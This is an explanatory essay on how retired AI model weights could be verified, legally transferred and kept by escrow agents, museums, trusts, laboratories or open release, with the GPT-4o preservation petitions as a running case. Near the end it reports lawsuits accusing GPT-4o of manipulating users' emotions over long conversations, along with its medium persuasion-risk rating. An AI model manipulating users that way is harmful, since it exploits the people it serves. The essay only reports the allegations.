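At least one leading AI company has delivered its weights by hand. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a nuclear weapons laboratory, announced an agreement to install OpenAI's newest reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) adds that the company would work with Microsoft on the installation and that its researchers with security clearances would consult on safety.

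That May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of a model called o3, according to Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, which is probably why someone brought the weights in person. The armed security was presumably there because the weights would be valuable to a thief.

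On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that Venado was running o3 on a classified network, for use by researchers at three nuclear laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Vox reports that the machine joined that network in August, but Los Alamos's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) described the move as already under way in mid-May. We therefore can't tell exactly when it joined, or how much of the three months after the delivery went into getting the model to work.

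OpenAI was still offering o3 to the public at the time of this deployment, and could help if something went wrong. The laboratory also had a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia chips, each combining a GPU with an ordinary processor, and staff used to running such machines. The case shows that a developer may agree to put its weights on a customer's hardware under strict security, but it is weak evidence that anyone could keep a model running after its developer had retired it. The public accounts don't describe how the laboratory checked the copy, or what will happen to it when Venado wears out.

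The chosen host also restricted access to the system. Vox reports that moving Venado to the secure network cut off some scientific projects. A similar host might keep a retired model's weights very safe but exclude most of the researchers who wanted them preserved.

### Checking the files

The custodian should check the files before trying to run the model. For each file, the developer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on every bit in it. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. The custodian repeats the calculation on its own copy and compares the results. If even one bit has changed, the two hashes will almost certainly differ.

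*Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a paper on removing the influence of training data from models, lists file sizes and SHA-256 hashes with its results and uses hashes to identify large weight files that are not in the package. In a transfer, the list of hashes should travel by a separate route, because someone who could replace the files in transit could also replace a list sent with them.

Matching hashes show that the custodian has the files the developer listed, but not that the developer listed the right ones. If the developer sent the March version of a model instead of the August version, every hash could still match.

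### Running fixed prompts

The custodian should next load the model, enter prompts for which the developer has recorded the original replies, and compare the new replies with the recorded ones. The custodian should use the same system prompt and settings, and for this test have the software always choose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). A wrong tokenizer or missing instruction is often obvious from the replies.

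The replies may differ slightly even if nothing is wrong. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same software ran the same prompt 1,000 times on Qwen-3-235B, a large model. The software always chose the most likely token, but the runs still produced 80 different replies.

The main reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs a huge number of additions, and their order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word.

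### Comparing output distributions

A more sensitive check is to compare the probabilities that the original and the copy assign to each possible next token. Suppose the original gave "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, while the copy gives 60% and 40%. Both would answer "yes" in the fixed-prompt test, so it would not detect the change.

A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the sum, over all possible tokens, of the copy's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the copy's probability to the original's. In this example, it is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.023. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

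*Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of companies that host models, uses a symmetrical version of this measure on a fixed set of 1,024 prompts. It converts the result to a score with a maximum of 100 and calls a service faithful at 99.5 or above, "drifted" from 95 up to 99.5, and quantized or modified below 95. A custodian could do the same, but would need to set its own limits by measuring how much the original system varies between runs.

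Karvonen and colleagues check a host's output using the random numbers that software usually relies on to pick tokens. If the host and the checker start from the same random seed, they should nearly always pick the same token. The checker runs the host's text through a trusted copy of the model and measures how strongly the copy would have favored a different token. When the host followed the rules, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly distinguish correctly served models from versions quantized to 4 bits.

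If a host provides only text, the checker can request many replies to the same prompts and test statistically whether they could have come from the original. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recommends such a test before anyone claims that two companies serve the same model. A failed test doesn't prove that the weights are wrong. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), one test flagged a hosted version of the model Mistral every time, while two others rarely did. The researchers traced the discrepancy to a missing space at the start of each reply.

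Wu and colleagues emphasize that text alone can't reveal which part of a service has changed. A custodian with the full package can investigate further by replacing the serving software or number format separately and repeating the test.

Ordinary benchmark scores are not a good substitute for these checks. Wu and colleagues examined seven hosted services and found little connection between how far each service's output strayed from a trusted reference and how well it answered a set of difficult science questions. Large occasional deviations coincided with worse results on long computer tasks, which give a fault more chances to cause trouble. Seven services are too few to establish a general rule, but a custodian that tested only short questions could miss this kind of fault.

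### Making the reference in time

Tests of behavior need a record of the original, and outsiders can't make one once the service has shut down. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes two collections of AI-written text, reports that it was too late to collect samples from the original GPT-3. It calls the model "probably lost forever", though OpenAI may still have the weights. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen hosted models in one study disappeared in two waves, in June and July 2026. It advises researchers to treat the raw outputs as their main record and to date every measurement.

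The developer should therefore record the prompts, replies, token probabilities, random seeds and settings before retirement. Anthropic's usual 60-day notice period would be a good time. A developer that forgets but keeps the weights and software can restart the model and make the record later, but it would be harder to show that the restarted system matches the one the public used.

### Repeating the checks on new hardware

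A custodian that preserves the files perfectly will still have to move the model to new machines. Supercomputers at Los Alamos now last around three to five years, according to Vox. The laboratory's Venado supercomputer uses Grace Hopper chips. The next two there, Mission and Vision, will use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin platform, according to the US nuclear security agency (NNSA, 2026).

Changing only the chip may have little effect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs* compared the same Llama model on two types of Nvidia GPU, and none of its three statistical tests detected a difference in more than about 14% of trials. But hardware differences can hide small faults. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed for two types of GPU, it became harder to detect that a host had slightly increased the randomness of one model's replies.

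The custodian should repeat the fixed prompts and distribution tests after each change, if possible while the old machine still works. It should also compare the results with the original developer's record, because small differences could otherwise accumulate over several generations of hardware without any single test revealing a problem.

### Why a transfer is normally a copy

A developer still has its weights after sending them to a custodian, whereas St. Luke's no longer had Spiro Nikolouzos as a patient after he left for a San Antonio nursing home. OpenAI, for example, could deliver o3 to Los Alamos without interrupting its own service.

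Even if the new custodian is meant to end up with the only copy, the developer should keep its own until the checks are complete. Otherwise a damaged file or missing tokenizer could be impossible to replace.

In a full transfer, the developer deletes every other copy of the model after handing it over. It might agree to this if the custodian wants exclusive control, or if fewer copies would reduce the risk of theft. The deletion is hard to prove. Copies may remain on serving machines, in backups, with a cloud partner or on a researcher's drive, and fine-tuned versions may contain most of the same weights.

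Proving that the custodian has the files is easier. Before the transfer, the developer could choose secret random numbers, hash each one together with the weight files, and give an auditor the numbers and the hashes. The auditor could later send the custodian one of the numbers and ask for the matching hash, which the custodian couldn't calculate without access to the complete files. But no similar test can show whether the developer has kept a copy, because a developer that had one could decline to use it.

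A developer can offer deletion logs, let an auditor watch it destroy drives, and sign a statement that no copies remain. If it encrypted every copy, it can destroy the keys instead, but then it has to show that it kept no spare key. These steps make deletion more credible and give the custodian grounds for complaint if a copy turns up, but none of them can rule out a copy that the auditor didn't know about.

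## Who may lawfully pass weights on

A developer needs the legal right to hand over a model, and other people may hold some of the rights. Clearing those rights can take years even when everyone is willing, as a California museum found with a small and harmless AI system. A hospital has no ownership rights to clear when it arranges a transfer, because patients aren't property.

### Five years for AlexNet

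AlexNet is an image-recognition network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their adviser Geoffrey Hinton created at the University of Toronto in 2012. Krizhevsky trained it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Its success persuaded most computer vision researchers to switch to neural networks.

*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) describes how Hsu, a curator at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, got permission to publish the code. In 2020 he asked Krizhevsky whether the museum could release it. Krizhevsky sent him to Hinton, who was then working at Google. Google owned the rights to AlexNet because it had bought Krizhevsky and Hinton's company, DNNresearch. Hinton put the museum in touch with the right team at Google.

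The museum and Google then worked on the release for five years. They had to identify the right version, because the code had changed many times and many online copies with the same name were re-creations based on the published paper. The museum released the 2012 code on March 20, 2025.

The AlexNet release does not seem to include the trained weights. *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (Hsu and Computer History Museum, 2025) mentions only source code. According to JikGuard's *AlexNet, the AI model that started it all*, the source folder is about 200 kilobytes. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, or about 240 megabytes at four bytes each, so they can't be in that folder. They could be elsewhere in the museum's online repository, but neither announcement suggests it.

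Google was a willing owner, and the system was already eight years old when Hsu first asked. It still took five years, about thirty times the 60 days' notice that Anthropic gives before retiring a model. Hsu doesn't explain the delay, and much of it may have been spent waiting. Publishing code for everyone also requires more care than giving a museum a confidential copy. But a developer that starts looking into rights on the day it announces a retirement is probably starting too late, especially if the engineers who can tell the versions apart have already left.

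### Trade secrets

Trade secret law is probably the strongest legal protection for a closed model's weights. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that has economic value because others don't know it and can't easily work it out, as long as its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The European Union's 2016 trade secrets directive has a very similar test.

An owner can share a trade secret with people who have agreed to keep it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty of confidentiality loses the property right in it. A developer could therefore deposit weights with a museum under a confidentiality agreement and keep trade secret protection, but an open-weight release would permanently end that protection.

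If the museum promises confidentiality for only five years, the developer may have trouble claiming in the sixth that it took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. A museum that lets visiting researchers copy the files would need a similar promise from each of them. The museum should also ask for a date or event after which it may publish, since otherwise it could have to keep the files confidential long after anyone cares about their secrecy.

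Weights can also lose protection with age. If anyone can download a better model for free, an old one may have no value to a competitor. The developer could reply that the old weights would reveal methods it still uses, which is plausible for a model retired last year and much less so for one retired twenty years ago.

### Does copyright protect weights?

Copyright would help a developer against strangers who had promised it nothing. But it is an open question whether copyright protects weights at all.

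American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and at least a little creativity. The Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that hard work and expense are not enough. Engineers choose a model's design, training data and goals, but software sets each weight, and no engineer could say why one is 0.013 rather than 0.014. A developer might argue that the engineers' choices shape the weights, or that weights are part of a computer program, which copyright covers. The first argument seems weak, because choosing how to run a process is different from choosing its output.

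Britain may be more favorable to developers. Its 1988 copyright act protects some computer-generated works and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. A developer fits that description well, though it would still have to show that a list of numbers is a literary work.

Companies already claim copyright in weights. After the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta sent GitHub, a site for sharing code, a copyright complaint about a tool for downloading them. The complaint did not lead to a court ruling on whether copyright covers weights.

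A developer and a custodian can work around this uncertainty by contract. The developer licenses whatever rights it has, and the custodian promises not to copy or publish the weights without permission. But a contract binds only those who sign it. If a thief took the files from the custodian and posted them online, and copyright turned out not to apply, the developer might have no claim against a stranger who downloaded them without knowing they were stolen. Developers therefore have a legal reason, as well as security reasons, to choose custodians carefully.

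The rest of the handover package is easier to classify. Copyright clearly protects the serving code and the documentation. Other companies may own parts of the code, so the developer also has to check their licenses.

### Munich and London on copies inside a model

Authors and photographers may also have claims if a model contains copies of their work. Two courts reached opposite results on this a week apart in November 2025.

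The music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models", GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that users could get them out without deceptive prompts. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that it did not matter to the court that the models stored the lyrics as probabilities, since people could still retrieve them. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on any infrastructure in Germany.

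OpenAI relied on an exception that allows copying for text and data mining, which means analyzing large collections by computer. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the judges accepted this for preparing training data but not for training itself. Wyczik objects in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the ruling stretches the meaning of "reproduction" and undermines the exception.

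In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the model was trained in Britain, according to Tobitt (2025). It still argued that Stability had unlawfully imported and distributed the model, which it called an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge agreed that something intangible could be an infringing copy, as Wilkins (2025) explains in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*. But Getty lost because Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained or stored a copy of its photographs, according to Adde (2026) in *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

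The Decoder, a technology news site, considers the rulings directly contradictory. They conflict in their general view of weights, but the evidence also differed. OpenAI's models produced lyrics on request, whereas the London judge found no stored photographs.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, suggest a test that could fit both results. They expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases.) But models often produce text partly at random. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of reproducing a certain poem each time someone asks, a person who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. A court would have to decide whether that counts as straightforward.

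### The appeals, and where to store a model

Neither ruling is final. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de. That month the same Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favor against Suno, an AI song-generation company. That judgment was not final either. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026.

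For now, Germany is a risky place to keep GPT-4o, the model whose users have campaigned hardest to save it. The Munich Regional Court's order binds only OpenAI, but GEMA could bring the same claim against a German museum. If the lyrics are in the weights, copying the weights onto a German server copies the lyrics, even if nobody runs the model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* says the court recognized the difficulty of removing training data from a model, and suggests output filters, licenses and retraining as ways to comply. Filters would not remove the stored lyrics, and retraining would not preserve the original model. A museum would do better to ask GEMA for a license or keep the weights in another country.

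European copyright law also lets museums, public libraries and archives copy works that are permanently in their collections to preserve them. A museum that owned a copy of the model could try to rely on this, but it would have to argue that the lyrics contained in the model's weights are part of its collection, which seems a weak argument.

In Britain, the trial ruling makes it fairly safe to store Stable Diffusion, at least with respect to Getty's photographs. It gives less protection to anyone storing a model that recites its training data. *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports Getty's argument that a model can be an infringing copy even if it contains no such copy, provided that making the model in Britain would have infringed copyright. If Getty wins, importing almost any model trained abroad on unlicensed work could be unlawful. Importers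 and distributors are liable only if they knew or had reason to believe that the article was an infringing copy (Popple and Acton, 2026), but after such a ruling a professional archive would find it hard to claim ignorance.

The European Union's highest court may not resolve the disagreement soon. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which does not bind the court, advises it not to answer the questions about training because nothing shows that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. Szpunar discusses the questions anyway and thinks that training involves reproduction, but he warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional.

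American courts have not settled the question either, although Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits against AI companies. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on Westlaw material. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross no longer existed by then, which shows that a claim over training data can outlive the company that did the training.

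Privacy law raises a similar problem. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. Otherwise, a custodian in the EU may be handling personal data just by storing the weights, and would need a legal basis to do so.

### Partners with rights in the model

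A developer may have promised some of its rights to a business partner. For example, under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. A partner with an exclusive right to sell access could object to a new host even if the developer approves. The partner may also hold its own working copy of the weights, which would make it an obvious candidate to take over.

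Other contracts can restrict a transfer. A news publisher may have licensed its archive for training on condition that the developer does not pass on the resulting model. Lenders may have a claim on all of a company's assets, including weights, and might need to consent to the transfer. If the developer built the model on someone else's open-weight release, the license for that release still applies. Meta's licenses for its Llama 3 models, for example, require anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the license. Export controls may also limit transfers abroad.

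The simplest remedy is to include a sentence in the original contracts that allows the developer to deposit a confidential copy with an archive. A partner would give up very little by agreeing to this at signing, but years later may have no reason to answer a letter asking for permission.

### When the developer goes bankrupt

In an American bankruptcy, the company's weights become part of its estate, which exists to pay creditors. A promise on the company's website to keep its models would have little force against that purpose. Even if the promise were a binding contract, the company or its trustee could usually reject it, leaving the other party with a claim for damages alongside the other creditors.

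A bankruptcy court can approve a sale to the highest bidder. In 2025, one approved the sale of the genetic testing company 23andMe, along with its customers' data, to a nonprofit led by its former chief executive. The nonprofit paid $305 million, outbidding a drug company that had offered $256 million. An archive could in principle buy an old model the same way, and the price might be low if no competitor wants it. But the archive would need money at short notice, and somebody would have to keep paying for storage until the sale.

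An arrangement made in advance is safer, but a contract that gives a museum the weights only if the developer goes bankrupt may fail, because US bankruptcy law overrides many clauses triggered by bankruptcy. A last-minute gift may also fail, because a trustee can try to undo transfers made in the two years before the filing if the company was already insolvent and received too little in return. The museum could reply that a confidential copy took nothing from the creditors, since the company kept the original and the weights stayed secret.

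The best protection is for the developer to deliver a copy under a license while it is still solvent. If a bankrupt company rejects a license of intellectual property, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets the licensee keep its rights for the rest of the term. The code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, so a museum holding weights that are still secret should qualify even if copyright does not protect them. The museum could not make the bankrupt company provide updates or technical help, which is another reason to obtain the complete package at the start.

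### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has several times required companies to delete models along with the data used to train them. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms as well as the pictures of people who had closed their accounts.

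In December 2023 the commission reached a settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. It would therefore have had to tell a museum that had received a copy of such a system to destroy it. The order did not bind third parties directly, but a museum that ignored the instruction would be taking a considerable legal risk, and a developer may insist on a contract that requires the museum to comply.

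Both companies agreed to these terms, so neither case tested how far the commission could go against a company that contested them. Neither case involved a general-purpose language model, either. If an order covered anything derived even partly from unlawful data, it could cover an entire model because of one unlawful source among thousands.

Copyright owners can also ask American courts to order the destruction of infringing copies. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked for the destruction of GPT models that incorporate its articles. Whether a court could grant this may depend on the question Lemley and Cooper discuss, because a model is harder to describe as an infringing copy of an article if it doesn't contain a copy of that article.

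Lawsuits can also protect weights from deletion for a while, because a company must preserve relevant evidence and old weights may show what a model had memorized. During such a case, the developer can usually give a custodian a copy, but deleting its own copy afterwards could be a serious mistake.

### Does a custodian become a developer?

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on companies that develop powerful models. Under their definitions, just storing a model generally does not make someone its developer. This matters because a museum would be reluctant to accept weights if it had to take on a developer's duties.

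| Law | Who has the main duties | Training computation | Custodian that only stores weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market | Stricter duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Not a provider |
| California SB 53 | Whoever trained a frontier model or began to | More than 10^26 operations | Not a frontier developer |
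| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | More than 10^26 operations | Not a developer, at least if the original developer keeps some rights |

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. That is twice the European threshold but a fifth of the American ones, so GPT-4 would fall outside both state laws no matter who held it.

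Running a model brings more responsibility than storing it, particularly in Europe. A host that builds a chat service around an old model and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of an AI *system*, a separate category in the act. It must, for example, make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The original developer normally remains the provider of the *model*. But under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, if a developer has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, a company that builds it into a product for the EU market also takes on the model provider's duties. A developer that forbids EU use in the handover contract could therefore shift its obligations to a host that ignores the ban.

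Modifying a model can also make its holder a provider or developer under these rules. The guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For GPT-4 that would be about 7 × 10^24 operations, far more than a museum would need for a repair. California's rule is less clear because its total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training, so someone who slightly fine-tunes a model already above the threshold has arguably trained a frontier model. The heaviest duties would still not apply to most archives, because SB 53 reserves them for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the same figure the RAISE Act uses.

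Under the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, anyone who received full intellectual property rights to a model would have counted as its new developer if the original developer kept none. Lawmakers later rewrote the definitions to resemble California's, so a custodian considering full ownership should check the law's final wording. A license that leaves the developer with some rights avoids the problem, but ownership would put the custodian in a stronger position if the developer later went bankrupt.

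These definitions also leave a gap when a developer closes and a museum stores its most powerful model. The museum has no duty under these three laws to publish a safety plan for the model, and the company that had the duty no longer exists. The transfer contract would have to specify who investigates and reports a theft or accident.

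## Choosing a form of custody

A transfer contract can make a custodian responsible for a model after its developer has closed, but this does little good unless the custodian will still exist and someone can enforce its promises. The five realistic choices are a commercial escrow agent, a museum or archive, a trust set up for a stated purpose, a second company or government laboratory, and an open-weight release, which makes everyone who downloads the files a custodian.

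| Form | Who holds the weights | Who may run them | Who pays | What triggers release | Who can enforce the terms | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial escrow | A paid agent | The agent, for tests; after release, the beneficiary | The developer or the beneficiary | An event named in the contract | The parties to the contract | Fees stop, or the parties disagree about the event |
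| Museum or archive | The institution | Its staff and approved researchers | Donors, taxpayers or the developer | A date, or the developer's consent | The developer, and public officials if it is a charity | The files survive but nobody can run them |
| Purpose trust | Trustees | Whoever the trust's terms allow | An endowment | The trust's terms | A named enforcer, or one a court appoints | Money runs out, or the enforcer loses interest |
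| Second company or laboratory | The company or laboratory | Its own staff and customers | Its ordinary budget | Usually none, since delivery is immediate | The developer | Priorities change and access narrows |
| Open-weight release | Everyone who downloads them | Anyone with the hardware, within the license | Each holder | Publication | The developer, against breaches of the license | Everyone assumes somebody else kept a copy |

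### How escrow works

Software escrow protects a business that depends on a small supplier's program. The business wants the source code if the supplier fails, but the supplier won't hand it over while still trading, so they leave it with a third party.

Codekeeper, a company that sells this service, uses the same arrangement for AI. The developer is the depositor, the business that relies on the system is the beneficiary, and Codekeeper is the agent between them. All three sign one agreement that specifies what the developer must deposit, how often it must update the deposit, and when the agent may release it. The deposit can include weights, training data, prompts and deployment settings. Codekeeper's system copies new material to a vault every day, and the company checks the vault monthly. Its examples of release conditions are insolvency, discontinued support and a material breach of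 contract.

Verification shows whether the deposit is usable. Codekeeper offers to rebuild the system in an isolated environment and see whether the models load. Escode, another escrow company, checks that a deposit is complete, is free of malware and can produce a working application. It also keeps a list of the outside software the deposit depends on. To verify a retired model, the agent would also need the developer's record of how the original behaved.

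The usual escrow terms suit a retired model badly in other ways. Its weights no longer change, so daily updates are unnecessary, but the software around them will eventually need repair as it ages. An ordinary escrow contract makes the depositor responsible for upkeep, and the depositor of a retired model has lost interest in it.

The product may also protect less than its name suggests. Codekeeper advertises that if a model is withdrawn, customers can recover the workflows they built on it and run them on the same model or a different one. An OpenAI customer could recover its own prompts and software this way, but not GPT-4o. According to stateofai.pages.dev, an unsigned guide for companies buying AI, sellers of proprietary models rarely let weights leave their platforms. The guide suggests that customers try to place their own fine-tuned weights in escrow, with quarterly updates.

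Most of this information comes from companies that sell escrow, so it shows what they offer but not how often a release has worked. Buyers should rely on the contract rather than the marketing. Codekeeper, for instance, advertises "AES256/512 encryption", although the AES standard has no 512-bit version.

Escrow also needs a beneficiary that can sign a contract and go to court. The scattered users of a chatbot can't easily do either, but an archive could sign a contract with terms that serve them.

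### Museums and archives

A museum has no commercial reason to hide an old model's failures, and it expects to outlast most technology companies. The Computer History Museum, which published AlexNet's code, has shown that it will take on difficult rights negotiations. Altman presumably had such an institution in mind when he promised to give GPT-4's weights to historians.

The most likely failure is that a museum keeps a drive in perfect condition for thirty years and only then finds that nobody on its staff knows how to run the model. The deposit agreement should therefore let the museum convert the files to new formats, pay outside engineers and lend a copy to a host under the same restrictions. It should also set a date for opening the model to researchers and name another institution to take over if the museum closes.

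Enforcement is weak unless the developer plans for it. A developer that makes an outright gift may have little say afterwards, whereas one that deposits a copy under a contract can sue if the museum breaks the contract. In the United States, a state's attorney general can also act against a charity that misuses its assets, but is unlikely to prioritize a case about an unread hard drive. If the developer goes out of business, the contract may pass to creditors who don't care about the model. It helps to give a second archive or a scholarly society its own right to enforce the contract.

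### Purpose trusts

In an ordinary trust, a trustee owns property for the benefit of particular people, who can take the trustee to court. A purpose trust serves an aim instead, such as maintaining a garden or keeping a company independent. It has no beneficiaries who can enforce it, so someone else has to oversee the trustee. For this reason, non-charitable purpose trusts are mostly invalid under English law.

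American law is more flexible. Many states have adopted versions of the Uniform Trust Code, a template for state law that allows people to create trusts for an animal's care. Because the animal can't sue, the person who creates the trust may appoint someone to enforce it. If they don't, a court can. Anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer.

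A similar trust could hold a retired model. It would give someone legal authority to insist on the model's preservation, which nobody now has, somewhat as a court gave Betancourt's daughter authority to decide for her father. But this person would enforce the trust's terms rather than the model's wishes, so nobody would have to decide whether the model has any.

The terms therefore have to be specific. A trustee can comply with "keep files matching these hashes in working order and give qualified researchers access", and a judge can tell whether the trustee has done so. Neither would know what "protect the model's wellbeing" required.

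Time limits may be a greater difficulty. The Uniform Trust Code generally allows enforcement of a noncharitable purpose trust for no more than 21 years. A trust created in 2026 could therefore lapse in 2047, when historians may only be starting to take an interest in the model. Delaware and the Cayman Islands permit purpose trusts with no such limit. In the Cayman version, only the appointed enforcer can sue. A trust for research or education might instead qualify as charitable, which would remove the time limit and allow the attorney general to enforce it. I think this is better for most models, because scientific use is much easier to defend as a charitable purpose than protecting the interests of a model that may not have any.

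The endowment should cover the enforcer's legal costs as well as storage, since an unpaid enforcer may decide not to sue. A court may also reduce an endowment it considers excessive, as when a New York judge cut the trust that the hotel owner Leona Helmsley left for her dog from $12 million to $2 million.

Nobody seems to have worked out a detailed plan for holding retired weights in a purpose trust. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, but instead of weights it holds shares that let its trustees elect company directors. Anima Labs and Upward Spiral have offered to help establish a nonprofit foundation whose aim is closer to holding retired weights. A foundation organized as a corporation could sign contracts and hire staff more simply than a trust, but its directors could change its plans more easily unless its charter prevented them.

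### Another company or a government laboratory

Of the custodians listed, only a second company or a laboratory is likely to already have the computers and engineers. Los Alamos, for example, could put o3 on its own supercomputer.

These organizations keep a model because it is useful to them, so they may stop keeping it when a better one becomes available. A competitor might also want the weights mainly to learn about the developer's methods. A classified laboratory may admit few outside researchers.

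The contract should require the holder to offer the weights to a named archive before it deletes them. Otherwise the search for a custodian begins again a few years later, possibly with nobody left at the developer who remembers the model.

### Publishing the weights

Open release removes the need to choose one custodian. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has done this at least twice. In March 2024 it published the 314 billion weights of Grok-1 under the permissive Apache 2.0 license (Damore, 2026, *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*). In August 2025 it released Grok 2, in the version Musk called Grok 2.5, which had been its best model of 2024. Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months, but unlike a contract, such a statement gives nobody a right to the weights.

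The second release came with more conditions. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that research and noncommercial use are free, commercial users must follow xAI's guidelines, and nobody may use Grok 2 to train other large AI models. These limits would hardly affect a historian, but they might matter to a company thinking of hosting the model.

Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* describes a package of 42 files totaling about 500 gigabytes, which needs eight GPUs with at least 40 gigabytes of memory each. Eight 40-gigabyte GPUs have only 320 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the full files. The launch command on xAI's download page makes the weights fit by loading them at 8 bits each, so a user who follows the instructions on the smallest suitable machine runs a rounded version of the published weights.

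That page, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists 7,813 downloads in a month. It also shows 92 requests for a company to host the model, but lists none that does. Some of the downloads may be automated or incomplete, but Grok 2 probably still has many custodians. Publication preserved the weights, yet people without eight GPUs have no obvious place to use the model.

Publishing the weights is the only form of custody that a developer can't undo. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that developers can't withdraw access to weights once they have published them.

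### What GPT-4o's users asked for

OpenAI also publishes some weights. In August 2025 it released an open-weight model in two sizes, its first since GPT-2, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025). But this was a new model made for release, not a retired one.

Requests for GPT-4o grew more modest as they failed. The largest petition was for OpenAI to keep offering the model in ChatGPT and to developers, and 量子位 counted 23,930 signatures on it by October 11, 2026. After OpenAI announced the February shutdown, other petitioners started asking for the files. *Save GPT-4o*, which had 472 signatures in October, proposes publishing the weights and architecture under a noncommercial research license. Damore's petition for open weights had 1,234 signatures by the day after the shutdown. Supporters of *OpenAI: Preserve Legacy GPT Models* want GPT-5.1 as well.

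The signature counts come from different dates, and the same person may appear in all of them. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that most supporters wanted a service they could use rather than an archive of files. This makes sense because few of them could run the files at home.

In late July 2026, a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights group, asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the Apache 2.0 license. If OpenAI was not ready to decide, the coalition wanted at least a public promise not to delete the weights. It argued that OpenAI itself had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous behavior.

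The argument omits that OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) also rates the model's persuasion risk as medium, and persuasion is close to what people have since complained about. 量子位 mentions seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 that accuse GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations. The ratings also date from August 2024, seven months before the version that the coalition wants. They are some evidence that release would be safe, but they provide the least evidence about manipulation, the most relevant danger for this model.

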